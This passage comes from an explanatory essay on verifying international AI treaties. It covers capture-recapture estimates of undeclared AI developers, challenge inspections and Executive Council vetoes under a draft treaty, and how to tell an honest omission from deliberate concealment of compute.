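Intelligence agencies can combine all these sources with intercepted messages and informants. They are expensive, but the large powers already pay for them and would watch each other's AI projects anyway. Their main weakness in a treaty is that they may not be able to show other states their evidence without revealing how they got it. Other governments would then have to trust the accuser. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* warns that states have reasons to spread misinformation about their rivals' secret programmes as well as their own.

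Small groups could escape all these methods. Scher cites research suggesting that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to create about half of the new techniques behind two well-known models, and he knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. Such groups would be far below the threshold for an actor declaration, so missing them would not make the list incomplete.

### Estimating how many are missing

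Inspectors could estimate the total number of AI developers by comparing two separate records of them. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake without catching them all. They catch some, mark them, put them back and count how many marked fish appear in a second catch.

Suppose chip records identify 24 developers in State A and company reports identify 20, with 16 developers in both. The number of known developers is:

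24 + 20 − 16 = 28

The company reports cover 16 of the 24 developers in the chip records, or two-thirds. If they cover the same share of all developers, the 20 they identify must be two-thirds of the total:

24 × 20 ÷ 16 = 30

An estimated two developers are therefore missing from both records. Even if the method's assumptions hold, the true total could easily be anywhere from 28 to about 33 because of chance alone.

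Like the earlier comparison of site and actor lists, the estimate depends on the two records having unrelated gaps. It can account for developers that both records missed by accident, but not for those that hide, since they will normally try to avoid both records. If State A has ten secret laboratories that use smuggled chips and file no reports, the real total might be 40, but the calculation would still give 30 because those laboratories don't affect any of the numbers used in it.

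The estimate can be too low even if nobody is hiding. Large developers are likely to appear in both records and small ones in neither. Suppose State A has 20 large developers, each with a 90% chance of appearing in each record, and 20 small ones, each with a 20% chance. On average each record would contain 22 developers and 17 would appear in both:

22 × 22 ÷ 17 ≈ 28

The true number is 40. Inspectors could reduce this error by estimating the numbers of large and small developers separately, although the numbers would then be very small.

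Other mistakes raise the estimate. If officials don't notice that two names belong to the same company, the overlap falls from 16 to 15 and the estimate rises to 32. The records must also cover the same period, since a developer that started in June cannot appear in a report for the previous year.

A third source would help test the estimate. If informants identified three developers that were in neither record, State A would have at least 31, and the estimate of 30 would be too low. But inspectors could not simply add the informants' names to the calculation, because intelligence agencies deliberately look for hidden organisations. Capture-recapture is safest as a warning. A result well above the number of known developers suggests that the list has gaps, but a result close to that number is only weak evidence that the list is complete.

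### What happens after an omission

A state that suspects another of leaving an actor off its list should first ask about it. Under Article XI of the MIRI draft, a state with a concern about another's compliance notifies that state, the head of the treaty's technical body and the Executive Council. The other state must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days to answer a similar request.

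Five days should be enough to establish whether a company exists and why it is not on the list. It may turn out to be a subsidiary of a listed developer, or to have used 900 chips when the threshold is 1,000. If it should have been listed, the state should amend its declaration, and the 15 days suggested earlier for reporting a new developer would be a reasonable deadline. In the amendment, the state should explain when officials first learned of the company and why they left it out. The treaty body should also keep the old version so that a state cannot gradually rewrite its record.

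If the answer is unconvincing, the other party can request a challenge inspection under Article X. The host must grant access within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call for an inspection. Meanwhile, the site can be kept under surveillance, and officials from a member state can inspect people and vehicles as they leave. This should make it hard to remove the hardware, since the eight-GPU servers needed to hold a thousand H100s weigh about 16 tonnes in total. Files are much easier to destroy, so inspectors would have a better chance of proving that a laboratory existed than of finding out what it had trained.

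The 24 hours also come at the end of a longer process. If the accuser asks for clarification first, the suspect has about six days' warning even if the Council decides immediately. In that time, 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation can do about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the draft's limit for a training run. An accuser with good evidence should therefore be able to go straight to an inspection.

Inspectors also need to know where to go, and a whistleblower may know the name of a secret unit but not where it keeps its chips, especially if it rents them abroad. The Executive Council can ask a state for more information, and a treaty with actor declarations should state explicitly that it can request contracts, payroll records and interviews with the people in charge.

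The MIRI draft limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one state's territory, unless the Council agrees to change the number. This protects states from harassment, but it makes random searches unlikely to work. If one of 300 suspicious buildings contained a secret laboratory, 20 random inspections would have about a 7% chance of finding it. Inspectors would first have to narrow the search using satellite images and informants.

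### When the suspect has a veto

Every challenge inspection under the draft requires a consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the US and China, so each could block inspections of its own territory. Other states could request inspections but not force them. If France suspected that an American laboratory was missing from the list, it would need US consent for an inspection. Adding members to the Council would make it more representative but would also give each new member a veto.

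The rule would work best against countries outside the Council when the US and China agreed about them. But those two countries have the most chips and the most advanced developers, and their secret laboratories are the ones other states have most reason to worry about.

The draft's alternative is the independent US and Chinese verification described earlier. This makes the two countries less dependent on inspections but does little for the other members. It could also leave one of the two with strong suspicions and no peaceful way to confirm them. As a last resort, Article XII allows pre-emptive action, including military action, which the Council reviews but does not have to approve beforehand. The US could therefore attack a Chinese laboratory without China's consent, even though it would need that consent to inspect the laboratory.

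A veto has a purpose, because neither government is likely to sign a treaty that lets its main rival enter any military building by alleging that there are chips inside. For much the same reason, the draft also requires both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors. But the Chemical Weapons Convention has no such veto. Its inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop them, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.

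That rule would not work unchanged in a Council of two, because excluding the suspect would leave the accuser to decide alone. A quota would be more practical. New START let the US and Russia each make up to 18 inspections a year without asking permission for each one. An AI treaty could let the US and China each choose a few of the 20 inspections in the other's territory without a vote, and keep the consensus rule for the rest. Both would have to choose carefully, since an inspection used on an ordinary warehouse could not be used on a better lead.

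Even without the veto, states might still not use their right to request an inspection. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as Scher notes. An accusation is embarrassing if inspectors find nothing, and governments often prefer to raise their suspicions quietly. A fixed quota might help with this too, because an inspection that both sides expected every year would seem less like an accusation.

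If negotiators keep the veto, they should at least decide how to interpret a state's use of it to protect itself. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation, and that other states could presume it indicated a more serious violation. Under the draft, however, a vote against an inspection is not a refusal of access, because the host has no duty to open the site until the Council agrees. The treaty could close this gap by requiring a state that blocks an inspection of its own territory to offer other evidence within a few days, such as electricity measurements or a visit by inspectors from a neutral country.

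### Telling a mistake from concealment

An omission can be innocent, and inspectors will rarely find a document that proves intent, so they would have to judge from the circumstances.

| Evidence | More likely a mistake | More likely concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Slightly above the threshold | Many times the threshold |
| Other records | The actor appears in company, tax or customs records | Those records are missing or altered |
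| Official knowledge | No office had connected the actor's different names | The government paid for the work |
| Response | The state corrects the whole entry and explains the error | The state admits only what others have already proved |
| Other errors | Some entries are too high and others too low | Nearly every error hides computing |

None of these signs is decisive. A ministry may omit its own laboratory because of bad record-keeping, as the American inventories of government AI show. Honest errors also tend to be omissions, because it is easier to forget a company than to invent one. Inspectors should therefore compare a state's errors with those of similar states. If most governments miss about 5% of their developers, but one misses 30% and all the missing developers are linked to its army, carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

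The state's response is probably the best guide to whether an omission was an honest mistake, because it shows how officials behave once they know about the problem. Assad's government amended Syria's chemical declaration repeatedly under pressure and still left large gaps. A government that had made an honest mistake would have good reason to search for similar ones and report them before anybody asked. If it had sealed its list of classified laboratories earlier, it could also open the relevant entry to show that the laboratory was on that list.

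Inspectors should have access to a laboratory missing from the list without first having to prove that the state left it out deliberately. A laboratory with 50,000 H100-equivalents is dangerous whether a minister hid it or a clerk forgot it. Intent matters more for the penalty. A state that reports its own omission before anyone asks should normally face no penalty, because otherwise an official who discovers a forgotten laboratory has a reason to keep quiet about it.
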